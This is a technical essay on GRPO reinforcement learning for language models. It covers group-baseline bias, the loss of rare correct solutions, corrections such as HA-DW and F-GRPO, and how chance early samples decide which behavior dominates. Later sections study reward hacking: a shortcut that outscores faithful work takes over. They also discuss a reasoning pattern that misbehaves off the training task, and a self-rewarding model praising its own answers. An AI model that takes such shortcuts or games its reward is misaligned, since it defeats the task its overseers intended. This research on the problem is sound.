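Correct: ((G − 1)/G) · (1 − p) / (1 − p^(G−1))

Wrong: −((G − 1)/G) · p / (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, a correct response gets 0.79 on average, where its true advantage is 0.90. A wrong response gets −0.17 instead of −0.10. (The first figure isn't 1 − 0.176 = 0.824 because groups with more successes, and so higher baselines, supply more of the correct responses.)

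Almost all of the shortfall for correct responses comes from the factor (G − 1)/G = 7/8, which a higher learning rate cancels. Multiplying by 8/7 gives a correct response 0.90, the value it should get. Leaving out unanimous groups hardly changes this value, because a group containing a correct response is unanimous only if the other seven responses are also correct, which has a one in ten million chance.

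After the same rescaling, the wrong response's penalty is still too large, at 0.19 instead of 0.10. But when a response to this prompt is wrong, the other seven are also all wrong 48% of the time, and then it gets no penalty, so its average penalty over all groups is 0.10.

A group of two is the extreme case. Every mixed pair has one success and one failure, so the baseline is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, whatever the policy's success rate p on the prompt. In a mixed pair, a success on a prompt the policy solves 1% of the time therefore gets the same credit as a success on one it solves 99% of the time, although the true advantages are 0.99 and 0.01. The prompt's difficulty affects only the probability of getting a mixed pair, which is 2p(1 − p).

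### Whether mixed groups are the right comparison

Yang and colleagues infer that a policy may learn too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones. They argue that it is fair to look only at groups with mixed rewards, because the other groups don't change the policy.

GRPO does not update on unanimous groups, but the ideal trainer it is compared with would, because it uses the true p as its baseline. After eight failures at p = 0.1, the ideal trainer would give each response −0.1. GRPO gives these responses 0 and offsets this with larger penalties in mixed groups. Its baseline is too high by 0.076 on average in the 57% of groups that are mixed, and too low by 0.1 in nearly all the others. Across all groups, the average error is exactly zero, as the revised paper states.

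Learning depends on the average update, which the group mean scales equally for hard and easy prompts. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient of the success probability at every difficulty, as *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a paper on training agents, also proves. At p = 0.1 and G = 8, 43% of groups contribute nothing, so updates from mixed groups average 1.76 times the overall average. The updates that a hard prompt does produce are therefore larger, on average, than the true gradient.

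If a trainer corrected the baseline to the true p in mixed groups but still skipped unanimous ones, its average update would fall about 5% short of the true gradient at p = 0.1 and 1% short at p = 0.5. This is because whether a group gets an update would depend on its sampled responses, which breaks the condition under which a baseline has no effect on the average update.

Restricting the analysis to mixed groups makes sense if the trainer redraws the same prompt until its group is mixed. Every visit to the prompt then produces an update, and nothing offsets the larger updates on hard prompts. But redrawing this way gives hard prompts too much weight, which is the opposite of the problem Yang and colleagues set out to fix.

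Their check on real data doesn't settle the matter either. They sampled eight responses per problem from Qwen3-4B-Base and picked 50 problems with exactly one correct response from each of two mathematics collections, MATH and DAPO-Math-17k. They then sampled 128 responses to each of these problems. Fewer than 16 of the 128 were correct on 24 of the MATH problems and 15 of the DAPO-Math-17k problems, so the original baseline of 1/8 had been too high on those problems but not on the rest.

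A single success in eight can come from a very hard prompt or from bad luck on an easier one. If all success probabilities p were equally common, prompts with one success in eight would have an average p of 0.2, so the baseline of 0.125 would usually be too low for them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which takes p as given, whereas a trainer knows only the number of successes, k.

### After dividing by the standard deviation

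Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor (G − 1)/G. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that dividing leave-one-out advantages by their own standard deviation gives exactly the GRPO advantages. This may be one reason *What Broke & Why* advises practitioners to expect leave-one-out training to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

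Theorem 4 of Yang and colleagues covers this case. The target for a correct response is now √((1 − p)/p), the advantage it would get in a very large group. For a group of eight, their formula gives:

| True success probability | Average advantage of a correct response in mixed groups | Large-group value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.09 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

A correct response now gets too little advantage on every prompt with p below 0.5, and on somewhat easier prompts too. With eight responses, it gets too little when p is below about 0.73 and too much when p is higher. Wrong responses are penalized too little when p is above about 0.27 and too much when p is lower.

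This time, the shortfall on hard prompts is real. Including unanimous groups barely changes the 2.09. The gap is 30% at p = 0.1 and 6% at p = 0.5, so no single learning rate can correct both. Bay and Yearick found the same shortfall in the size of the whole update.

With a large group, GRPO's weighting matches the arcsine objective, and a small group moves it back toward plain success probability. A group of eight is therefore a drawback for a trainer who wants the arcsine weighting, but not for one who wants the highest average success rate.

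### The proposed correction

Yang and colleagues propose to fix the bias with History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running average C of the policy's success rate over recent batches and treats a prompt as hard if its group's average is below C and as easy if it is above. It then multiplies each advantage by

λ · exp(±|k/G − C|)

The sign is positive for correct responses to hard prompts and wrong responses to easy ones, and negative for all others. The constant λ is the same for all prompts. With C = 0.5 and λ = 1.3, the advantage of a lone success in a group of eight is multiplied by 1.89, and the advantages of the seven failures are multiplied by 0.89.

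The multiplier for the success is 2.1 times that for the failures. For a prompt with p = 0.1, this is close to the ratio of 1.9 needed to correct the balance between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses across all mixed groups. For a group with exactly one success, a ratio of 1.3 would be enough. The bias also depends on group size and how far p is from 0.5, but HA-DW uses the distance from C and ignores group size. If the policy solves 80% of its training problems, HA-DW treats a prompt with five successes in eight as hard and raises the credit of its correct responses. By Theorem 1, that credit should be lowered for a prompt with that success rate. The proof that HA-DW reduces the bias holds only for λ within a certain range, which differs between prompts.

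HA-DW also stops the advantages in a group from adding up to zero, even on average over all groups, which a better estimate of p in the baseline would not do by design. In the example, the upward push on the lone success is 2.1 times the total downward push on the failures. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) examines methods that weight successes and failures unequally, though not HA-DW in particular. It finds that with the common optimizer Adam, such a net push raises or lowers the probability of rarely sampled tokens across the whole vocabulary. HA-DW might therefore change how varied the policy's responses are, apart from any bias it removes.

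Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of tokens. They used each algorithm to train Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from MATH, with groups of eight. With HA-DW, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose in all nine combinations of model and algorithm, by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and on two coding benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.4 points. For the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, average mathematics accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.7%. Five repeated runs of this comparison showed gains on every benchmark, and when both versions generated the same number of tokens, the gain was 1.5 points. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 test problems, the improvement was concentrated in the hardest problems.

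It is less clear that these gains come from removing bias. Doubling the group size to 16 cuts the bias at p = 0.1 from 0.076 to 0.023 and reduces the other noise as well, yet it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average only to 47.0%. HA-DW with groups of eight gained more than four times as much. More than half of that gain depended on λ, since the average was only 47.4% with λ = 1. But λ scales all advantages equally, so it can't correct an error that varies with difficulty, and AdamW, the optimizer used in these experiments, largely cancels such a constant factor. More likely, most of the improvement came because extra credit for rare successes helps on these benchmarks, whether or not the original credit was biased.

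That extra credit makes errors in the marks more harmful. When Yang and colleagues flipped the marks on some of the hard training prompts, average accuracy fell by 3.0 points with GRPO and by 4.6 with HA-DW, which reduced HA-DW's lead from 2.2 points to 0.6.

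## Which correct answers small groups fail to sample

A better baseline can only correct the credit given to responses in the group. A correct response that the policy didn't sample gets no credit, and the update favors the correct responses that appeared.

Suppose a policy solves a geometry problem half the time, nearly always with algebra, and 2% of all its responses reach the answer through a geometric argument. A group of eight responses has an 85% chance of containing no geometric solution. Almost all of those groups still contain both correct and incorrect responses, so training on them reinforces algebra and provides no reward signal for the geometric argument.

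### The chance of an update without the rare approach

Let t be the part of the success probability p that comes from the rare approach. The chance that none of G responses uses it is (1 − t)^G. Two of the cases this covers give no update: all G responses are wrong, with probability (1 − p)^G, or all are correct by other approaches, with probability (p − t)^G. Subtracting them leaves the chance of an update that misses the rare approach:

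(1 − t)^G − (1 − p)^G − (p − t)^G

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived this formula in February 2026. For t = 0.02 it gives:

| Success probability | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

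Medium-sized groups are the most likely to change the model without sampling the rare correct approach. In very small groups, the responses are often all correct or all wrong, and the model then doesn't change, while a group of 64 includes the rare approach 73% of the time. The probability of missing it while still changing the model peaks at six responses on prompts the model answers correctly half the time, and at larger group sizes on harder or easier prompts.

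The formula applies per group, though, and a larger group takes more compute. Eight groups of eight contain as many responses as one group of 64, and the rare approach appears an average of 1.28 times in either case. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update per group is also the same apart from the factor (G − 1)/G. With small groups, the rare approach therefore receives about the same credit on average, but less regularly. Because the policy changes between groups, an approach that is absent from early groups may appear less often in later ones.

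### Frequency against credit

The advantage GRPO gives a correct answer depends on how many answers in its group are correct, not on how unusual its method is. A lone success in a group of eight gets +2.65. In an evenly split group, every success gets +1, so a rare geometric solution gets no more credit than the algebraic ones beside it.

Even when the rare approach is the only one that works, the larger credit each success receives only partly makes up for how rarely successes occur. With p = t = 0.02 and groups of eight, successes are 25 times less common than on a prompt with a 50% success rate, and their total upward push is about nine times smaller.

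A rare correct response can also lose probability in an update that gives it a positive advantage. For example, a policy might store one adjustable score for each possible response and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. One correct response has probability 0.48, another has 0.02, and fifty wrong ones have 0.01 each. A group of eight contains the common correct response three times, the rare one once and four different wrong ones. Each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the common response's score rises by three units, the rare one's rises by one, and the scores of the four sampled wrong ones each fall by one.

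For a small step, a response gains probability only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise, which is 0.48 × 3 + 0.02 × 1 − 0.04 × 1 = 1.42. The rare response's score rises by only 1, so its probability falls even though it is correct and in the group. Its probability would have fallen further if a fourth copy of the common response had taken its place.

In this example, larger groups don't reverse the outcome on average, because the update still follows the gradient of p, and p rises fastest when the update favors the correct response that is already common. A language model shares parameters between responses, so making one solution more likely may also make a similar one more likely, and the competition between correct responses can be weaker or stronger than in this example.

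Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyze a trainer that samples once and then fully optimizes the policy against a KL penalty. It treats a correct response that it never sampled as wrong. They prove that correct responses with higher initial probability are more likely to gain probability, which they call selection bias. They also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which a correct response gains probability in proportion to its initial probability. But as in Mroueh's calculation, proportional gains don't change the relative probabilities of correct responses, so in their model only the missed samples can change them.

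### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers usually look for this kind of loss by comparing pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, with pass@n for large n, the probability that at least one of n responses is correct. Gai and colleagues found that the GRPO-trained model was 9.5 points ahead of the untrained model at pass@1, still slightly ahead at pass@2048, and 3.8 points behind at pass@8192.

Pass@n measures the loss of rare approaches only indirectly. On a single prompt, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that one sample is correct, so for a given n it depends only on p. If a policy drops its geometric solution but solves the problem more often overall with algebra, pass@n goes up. A fall in pass@n across a set of prompts means that p has fallen on some of them, perhaps ones where only the neglected approach works.

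Suppose training raises one problem's success rate from 50% to 80% and lowers another's from 2% to 0.2%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 40%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 70%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also predicts that the losses will occur on problems the untrained model occasionally solves, because performance can't drop much on problems it never solves.

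The loss varies greatly between models. In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with groups of eight and measured pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO lowered the average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 59.7% to 46.2%, but raised it slightly for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 68.4% to 69.0%. The Qwen model's responses still became more alike. At the start of training, nearly all of 16 responses to a prompt had different openings, but by the end only 66% did.

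RLVR can expand as well as narrow the set of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the untrained model failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during ordinary training. The model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains.

### Group sizes from 2 to 32

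Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with five group sizes and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. They also collected 1,263 correct responses that the untrained model was very unlikely to write, and measured how far training lowered their average log-probability per token.

| Group size | pass@1 | pass@256 | Fall in log-probability of rare correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.9% | 70.5% | – |
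| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

Pass@1 rises steadily with group size. Pass@256 is lowest at a group size of eight, where it is below the untrained model's. A fall of 0.68 in mean log-probability means the typical probability of each token in the rare responses roughly halved. This pattern resembles the formula's, with the most damage at intermediate group sizes.

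However, this is weak evidence that the formula is the cause. Plyusov and colleagues attribute the good result for pairs to infrequent updates and slow change, but training with pairs gained 25 points of pass@1, nearly as much as training with groups of eight. Total sampling also differs, since groups of 32 draw 16 times as many responses per pass over the data as pairs do. When they kept groups of eight but cut the learning rate by about a third, pass@256 rose from 64.1% to 69.2%, so much of the dip at eight may come from the size of the updates.

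They also simulated a policy with 128,000 possible responses, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct responses grew at every group size, but at middle sizes it concentrated on a few of them. The set-up comes from *BroRL* (2025), which argues for large groups because they reduce the possible harm from unsampled responses. The simulation probably exaggerates the concentration, because it multiplies the update for each sampled response by that response's probability, a factor that GRPO's probability ratio cancels.

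The pattern was different in a maze test where each maze had one accepted path. A small model trained with GRPO reached a final pass@256 of 67.3% with groups of four and 76.9% with groups of 128, with no dip at the group sizes in between. Accuracy over many attempts often fell early in training and then recovered. The early fall can't come from losing alternative accepted paths through the same maze, because each maze had only one.

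### Reducing the weight of easy groups

Plyusov and colleagues' remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by a "focal weight":

(1 − k/G)^γ

Here k is the number of correct responses, and γ, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the weighting. In a group of eight, the weight is 0.94 with one success and 0.35 with seven. With this weighting, the prompt's update is largest when a third of the responses are correct, instead of half.

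The weight is the same for every response in a group, so it can't favor a rare solution over a common one in the same group. It can only weaken updates on prompts the policy already solves often. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* provides some independent support for doing this. It found that pass@256 improved when updates came only from problems with no success in eight responses, and could fall when updates came from problems with more successes.

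With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6% and its pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%. Across three models and three algorithms, pass@256 in mathematics rose by 3.9 points on average, and pass@1 never fell. Plyusov and colleagues chose γ from three values based on pass@1 in mathematics, which gives F-GRPO a small advantage in the comparison.

The lower learning rate alone gave 37.8% pass@1 and 69.2% pass@256, so it achieved less than half of the gain in pass@1 but more than four-fifths of the gain in pass@256. F-GRPO preserved rare solutions better than plain GRPO with the same group size. On 89 of 97 prompts, it gave more total probability to the five correct responses that the untrained model was least likely to produce.

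### Rare proofs that the policy did sample

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied formal theorem proving. A model writes proofs in the language Lean and a program checks every step, so a guess or a faulty argument can't pass. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems, with 32 proofs per theorem. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO clearly improved the success rate for up to 16 attempts, but with hundreds of attempts the trained model did worse than the model before GRPO.

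For 800 training problems, they ranked the sampled proofs by probability under the initial model and checked which correct ones had become more probable by the end of training. Likely proofs often became more probable, but the least likely almost never did. They call this rank bias. The missing-sample formula can't explain it, because the policy had sampled all of these proofs.

He et al. suspect the optimizer, because GRPO's objective doesn't favor common proofs over rare ones. Competition between responses, as in the example with 0.48 and 0.02, could also produce this bias without any fault in the optimizer. Their measurement compares the first and last models, so it also includes the effects of updates from other theorems.

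Their correction, the unlikeliness reward, lowers the reward of correct proofs that the policy already finds likely:

reward = 1 − 0.25 · (G − rank)/G

The reward for a correct proof rises with its rank, from about 0.76 for the most likely proof in the group to 1 for the least likely. Wrong proofs still get 0. A second remedy is to make several updates on the same samples. Clipping stops the likely proofs from gaining further after the first updates, so the later updates reinforce the rare ones.

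| Training | Theorems solved during training, of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The last three runs also had a KL penalty five times as strong. On its own, the stronger penalty prevented the decline in results with many attempts but barely improved on the untrained model. The unlikeliness reward improved results with many attempts and slightly worsened them with one or two. A larger run with this reward reached a pass@128 of 88.8% on the held-out theorems, against 87.5% for DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained model, a difference within the reported error.

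The trade-off was similar on ordinary mathematics. When Plyusov and colleagues applied the unlikeliness reward to Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 rose from 64.1% to 69.1% while pass@1 stayed about the same. Gai and colleagues' method, which gives extra credit to unlikely correct responses and extra penalties to unlikely wrong ones, did better on both measures, with a pass@256 of 73.8% and a pass@1 of 37.7%. Park and colleagues divide each response's contribution by an estimate of how often it should appear, and also change the weights of individual tokens. This raised the Llama model's pass@64 from 46.2% to 57.5%, still below the untrained model's 59.7%.

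None of these corrections can reinforce a response that is never sampled. In *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model overtakes the 8-billion one once each has 32 or more attempts, which they attribute to the smaller model's more varied solution strategies. They therefore train the larger model on groups sampled mostly from a smaller one at first, then gradually return to the larger model's own responses. Using a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way improved the 8-billion model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 8.8% over standard GRPO.

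## How early samples decide which rewarded behavior takes over

Rare correct responses start at a disadvantage, but chance can also make one behavior more common than another when both start out equally common and earn the same reward. A behavior here means any recognizable kind of response, such as solving a geometry problem with algebra. If the policy samples one behavior more often in the first few groups, training makes it more likely, so it also appears more often in later groups.

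### Advantage times frequency

Suppose the policy stores one adjustable score for each behavior, as in the earlier example with individual responses. The average policy-gradient update then changes the score of behavior a in proportion to

π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

Here π(a) is the behavior's probability, r(a) is its average reward, and r̄ is the policy's average reward. The first factor is π(a) because a behavior gets credit only when the policy samples it. The second factor is the behavior's advantage.

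If A and B both always succeed, they have the same advantage, 1 − p, but the commoner one collects it more often. The logarithm of the ratio π(A)/π(B) therefore changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − p) · (π(A) − π(B))

If the model produces behavior A with probability 0.2 and behavior B with probability 0.1, A's score rises twice as fast as B's, so A pulls further ahead. The effect fades as the success rate p approaches 1, because a success is then hardly better than the average response. If A and B are equally likely, neither gains on the other on average, but if one gets ahead by chance, its lead grows.

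In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyzed a policy that mixes several fixed sub-policies and learns only how much weight to give each. They proved that, with exact gradients and very small steps, the weight of every sub-policy that earns less than the highest reward falls to zero. They also proved that when two sub-policies with unequal weights both earn the highest reward, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps rising.

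The result depends on how updates change the policy's probabilities. Following the gradient in small steps creates the feedback loop, but in Mroueh's calculation, which fully optimizes the policy in each round, the ratio of A to B never changes.

### One-sided groups

Suppose A and B each have probability 0.1 and always succeed, and everything else fails. Many groups will contain only one of the two:

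| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with a success that contain only A or only B | 84% | 63% | 32% | 7% |

In a group of four with one A and three failures, standard GRPO gives A an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. For simplicity, suppose all failures count as one behavior and each unit of advantage moves a score by 0.1. A's score then rises by 0.17, the failures' score falls by 0.17, and B's score doesn't change.

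After this update, A has a probability of 13.3% and B has 11.2%. B also gained, because the failures lost probability, so B's probability alone doesn't show a problem. But A now makes up 54% of the successes, up from half.

That lead would grow even if the trainer used the exact average gradient from then on. A would account for 66% of the policy's successes once its success rate reached 95%, and 74% once it reached 99%. With small groups, training is less predictable. The next success is still B 46% of the time, and a few groups whose only successes were B would reverse the lead.

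How much luck matters also depends on how widely the behavior applies. If A and B are two ways of solving one particular problem, the relevant sample is mostly the G responses to that problem. If they are general habits, the sample includes the responses to every prompt in the batch. A batch of 128 prompts with eight responses each would contain about 102 examples of each habit, and the two counts would typically differ by about 14. Luck in small groups is therefore much more likely to decide which method takes over on a single problem than which habit takes over across the whole training set.

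### Equal starts that end far apart

The research group Geodesic simulated this loop in a July 2026 LessWrong post. The policy chooses among three actions, two with the same high reward and one with a lower reward. With exact gradients, the high-reward action that starts out more likely comes to dominate.

They then started the two good actions at equal probability and used sampled updates with the leave-one-out baseline. With large batches, a low learning rate and many steps, the final policies were fairly close together. With small batches, a high learning rate and fewer steps, the policies spread much further apart, and some runs strongly favored one action while others favored the other. The simulation changed all three settings together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

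The same mathematics applies when different reasons for acting earn the same reward. In another simulation, the policy mixed three patterns of thinking. One usually failed the training task. The other two succeeded equally often in training, but one of them led to bad behavior on other tasks. Runs that began with different mixtures of these two patterns had identical learning curves during training but very different results on the other tasks.

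In these simulations, each behavior's reward is fixed. *Physics of RL*, a blog post from March 2026, uses a model in which a way of reasoning also improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, so an early lead can become a real difference in skill. Someone comparing two ways of reasoning after training might conclude that the more successful one took over because it was better from the start, when it had only had more practice.

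### When the shortcut pays more

Geodesic also simulated a choice between faithful work and a shortcut that always earns a reward of 1.0. Faithful work earns 0.8 on average because the model can properly solve only 80% of the tasks. The shortcut takes over when the two start out equally likely, but if it starts out rare enough, the policy learns faithful work first.

The push on a behavior is its frequency times its advantage, so a common behavior can be reinforced more than a rare one with a larger advantage. Suppose faithful work starts at 20% of samples and the shortcut at 2%, and the rest are failures. The average reward is 0.18. The push on faithful work is 0.20 × 0.62 = 0.124, while the push on the shortcut is 0.02 × 0.82 = 0.016.

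This lead is temporary. If faithful work later reaches 97% and the shortcut 3%, the average reward is 0.806. Faithful work then has a slightly negative advantage, while the shortcut still has an advantage of 0.194. With exact gradients, enough training always leads to the shortcut, because it has the highest reward.

Small batches make it less certain when each behavior gets reinforced. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points that led to faithful work under exact gradients sometimes led to the shortcut under sampled gradients, because the policy happened to take the shortcut early. A low starting probability for the shortcut made this less likely but didn't rule it out.

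In GRPO with binary correctness rewards, once nearly every response is faithful, nearly all remaining updates favor the shortcut. On tasks that faithful work can solve, groups are all correct and give no update. On the remaining fifth of tasks, groups are all wrong and also give no update, unless a response takes the shortcut. At a shortcut rate of 3%, about 22% of groups of eight on these tasks contain at least one shortcut, and a lone shortcut gets an advantage of +2.65.

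### Baselines that commit too early

A baseline doesn't change the average update, but it can change the policy a run ends with. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Beyond variance reduction* with two baselines that produce equally noisy gradients. Gradient variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so setting the baseline the same distance above or below its minimum-variance value increases the noise equally.

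They tested a three-armed bandit, a problem in which the policy repeatedly picks one of three options with fixed rewards, here 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy picked the worst option 88% of the time, the middle one 12% and the best one only 0.6%. They ran each baseline 15 times:

| Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Minimum-variance value minus 0.5 | Quick commitment, sometimes to the option worth 0.7 |
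| Minimum-variance value | Some runs settled on the option worth 0.7 |
| Minimum-variance value plus 0.5 | Every run reached the best option |
| Policy's expected reward | Every run reached the best option, though sometimes slowly |

When the baseline is low, most sampled choices receive a reward above it, so almost any choice becomes more likely once sampled. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. A high baseline makes mediocre choices less likely, so the policy keeps trying others.

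The failure is starker in a two-armed example where one option earns 1, the other earns 0, and the baseline is −1. Even the worthless option gets a credit of +1 whenever the policy picks it. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, the policy settled on the worthless option in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Chung and colleagues also proved that with any fixed negative baseline, there is some chance that the policy will pick the worthless option forever.

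These experiments used natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient so that an update's effect depends less on how the policy is parameterized. In this setting, it divides the update to the sampled option by that option's probability, so a rare option gets a very large update when sampled.

### How fast a policy can stop exploring

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) measures this tendency with a committal rate. Suppose the policy happens to pick the same option at every step. The committal rate is the largest exponent α for which the probability of picking anything else shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps.

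A rate of 1 is the dividing line. If the chance of trying something else is 1/n for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, the policy is certain to do so eventually, but if the chance is 1/n², there is a 50% probability that it never will.

Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate when rewards are positive, because the probability of trying any other option shrinks exponentially. Using the policy's expected reward as the baseline lowers the rate to exactly 1. As one option takes over, the expected reward approaches that option's reward, so the option's advantage shrinks toward zero. This slows the takeover just enough that the policy keeps trying the other options.

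Mei and colleagues proved that with this baseline and a suitable learning rate, natural policy gradient reaches the best option with probability 1. The variance of its updates can still grow without limit, so the guarantee can't come from lower variance. The guarantee is also of little use for runs of ordinary length. In a simulation with 20 options and very noisy rewards, the policy started with 88% of its probability on an option with an average reward of 0.95, while the best option averaged 0.97, and it took about eight million updates to move away from the worse option.

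### What carries over to GRPO

The 5%, 14% and 22% failure rates don't apply to GRPO. With right-or-wrong marks, the group mean is never below 0, so a response marked wrong never gets positive credit. The policy can stay stuck on one wrong response for a long time, but groups made up entirely of that response don't make it more likely.

GRPO also doesn't use the natural policy gradient, so it doesn't divide each update by the response's probability. Chung and colleagues proved a convergence result for the ordinary gradient on the two-armed problem, although they saw committal behavior with it in other experiments. In their three-armed test, the closest match to GRPO is the expected-reward baseline, which GRPO's group mean estimates. All 15 runs with that baseline reached the best option.

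Taken literally, GRPO's committal rate is zero for any response that always gets the same reward, even a correct one. If the policy samples only that response, all the rewards in each group are equal and the policy doesn't change. However, each group that contains A and some failures but not B makes A more likely relative to B, so a run of such groups can put A ahead. The committal rate doesn't capture this because its definition assumes that the policy samples the same response every time.

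Graded rewards bring back part of the three-armed problem. With Chung and colleagues' starting policy, a group of eight contains the option worth 0.7 about 64% of the time and the best option about 5% of the time. Suppose a group has two responses worth 0.7 and six worth 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each of the two an advantage of +1.73, the same as if both had earned the full reward of 1, so nothing in this group shows that a better option exists. The policy can still recover if it later samples the best option, but training may end before then.

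GRPO can therefore commit early to one of several successful behaviors, or to a partly successful one when rewards give partial credit. If the rewards are correct, GRPO doesn't have the mechanism that made a worthless option take over in the two-armed example.

### What trained language models show

Barzdukas and colleagues ran the clearest language-model test. They built small models with known sub-policies, then trained them with reinforcement learning. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 1B learned from 1,500 example answers to respond as either "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions are otherwise identical.

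They then trained the model only on questions labeled A. The probability of Alice rose to nearly 1, and accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's score. Accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. This confirms that training can change which behavior a model uses while leaving its underlying ability much the same. But Alice and Bob earn different rewards on questions labeled A, so the experiment doesn't test which of two equally rewarded behaviors takes over.

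In a second experiment, the model learned three sub-policies that answer questions labeled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. These sub-policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples, respectively. Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model on questions labeled 2025, which both the 2025 and 2026 sub-policies answer correctly. The 2025 sub-policy, which had supplied more examples than the 2026 one, ended with 81% of the responses.

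Most of that rise came from the 2024 sub-policy, which refused and received no reward. If the other two had shared its probability in their original ratio of 3 to 1, the more common one could have reached 75% at most. It reached 81%, which suggests that it also gained on the other, equally rewarded sub-policy, as the theorem predicts. This inference assumes that the model reproduced the 3-to-1 ratio before training began. The next round of training, on questions labeled 2026, reversed that lead because only the rarest sub-policy succeeded, and its share rose to 96%.

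Responses rarely repeat word for word, so the loop depends on reinforcement of one response making others of the same kind more likely. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured this effect using correct solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to MATH-500 problems. They compared the score vectors of pairs of solutions to see whether making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which had weak or negative effects on each other.

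They also prove, under assumptions about the learning rate and response length, that GRPO, DAPO and GSPO tend to concentrate on one strategy per problem. In their experiments, accuracy dropped sharply late in training, which they attribute to the loss of other strategies. A KL penalty did not prevent the drop. They prove that a fixed penalty can't stop concentration when one strategy's reward is far enough above the next highest, but the proof doesn't cover strategies with equal rewards.

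Their remedy uses another language model to suggest several solution methods for each training problem, samples a group of responses for each method, and adds a term that balances progress across the methods. It beat strong baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models. The suggested methods also give the policy new information during training, so the improvement can't be credited to balancing alone.

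Chance can send GRPO runs in different directions when the reward is loose enough. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained 60 copies of the same Qwen3.5-2B model on the same prompts in the same order, with groups of 16. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The rating question had two wordings, each used in 30 runs. Every run ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, some wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one praised its own answer as deserving full marks. Runs would probably diverge much less with a fixed verifier, because in these runs a change in the model could also change the reward.

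The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the product of frequency and average advantage to predict how behaviors change during reinforcement learning. A related formula for reward, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. This is good evidence that the starting model and the spread of rewards predict how much a run will improve, but it doesn't directly test which of two equally rewarded behaviors will take over.

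According to the same report, a behavior with no average advantage stays about as common as it was before reinforcement learning. For example, a tone of voice that is equally common in right and wrong responses has an average advantage of zero, so only chance changes how common it is. Geodesic's finding that a trait the reward ignores can take over involves a different case, in which the competing traits are two ways of succeeding and failures are a separate behavior. Both traits therefore have a positive average advantage until the failures disappear, and the more common one gets more of the credit.

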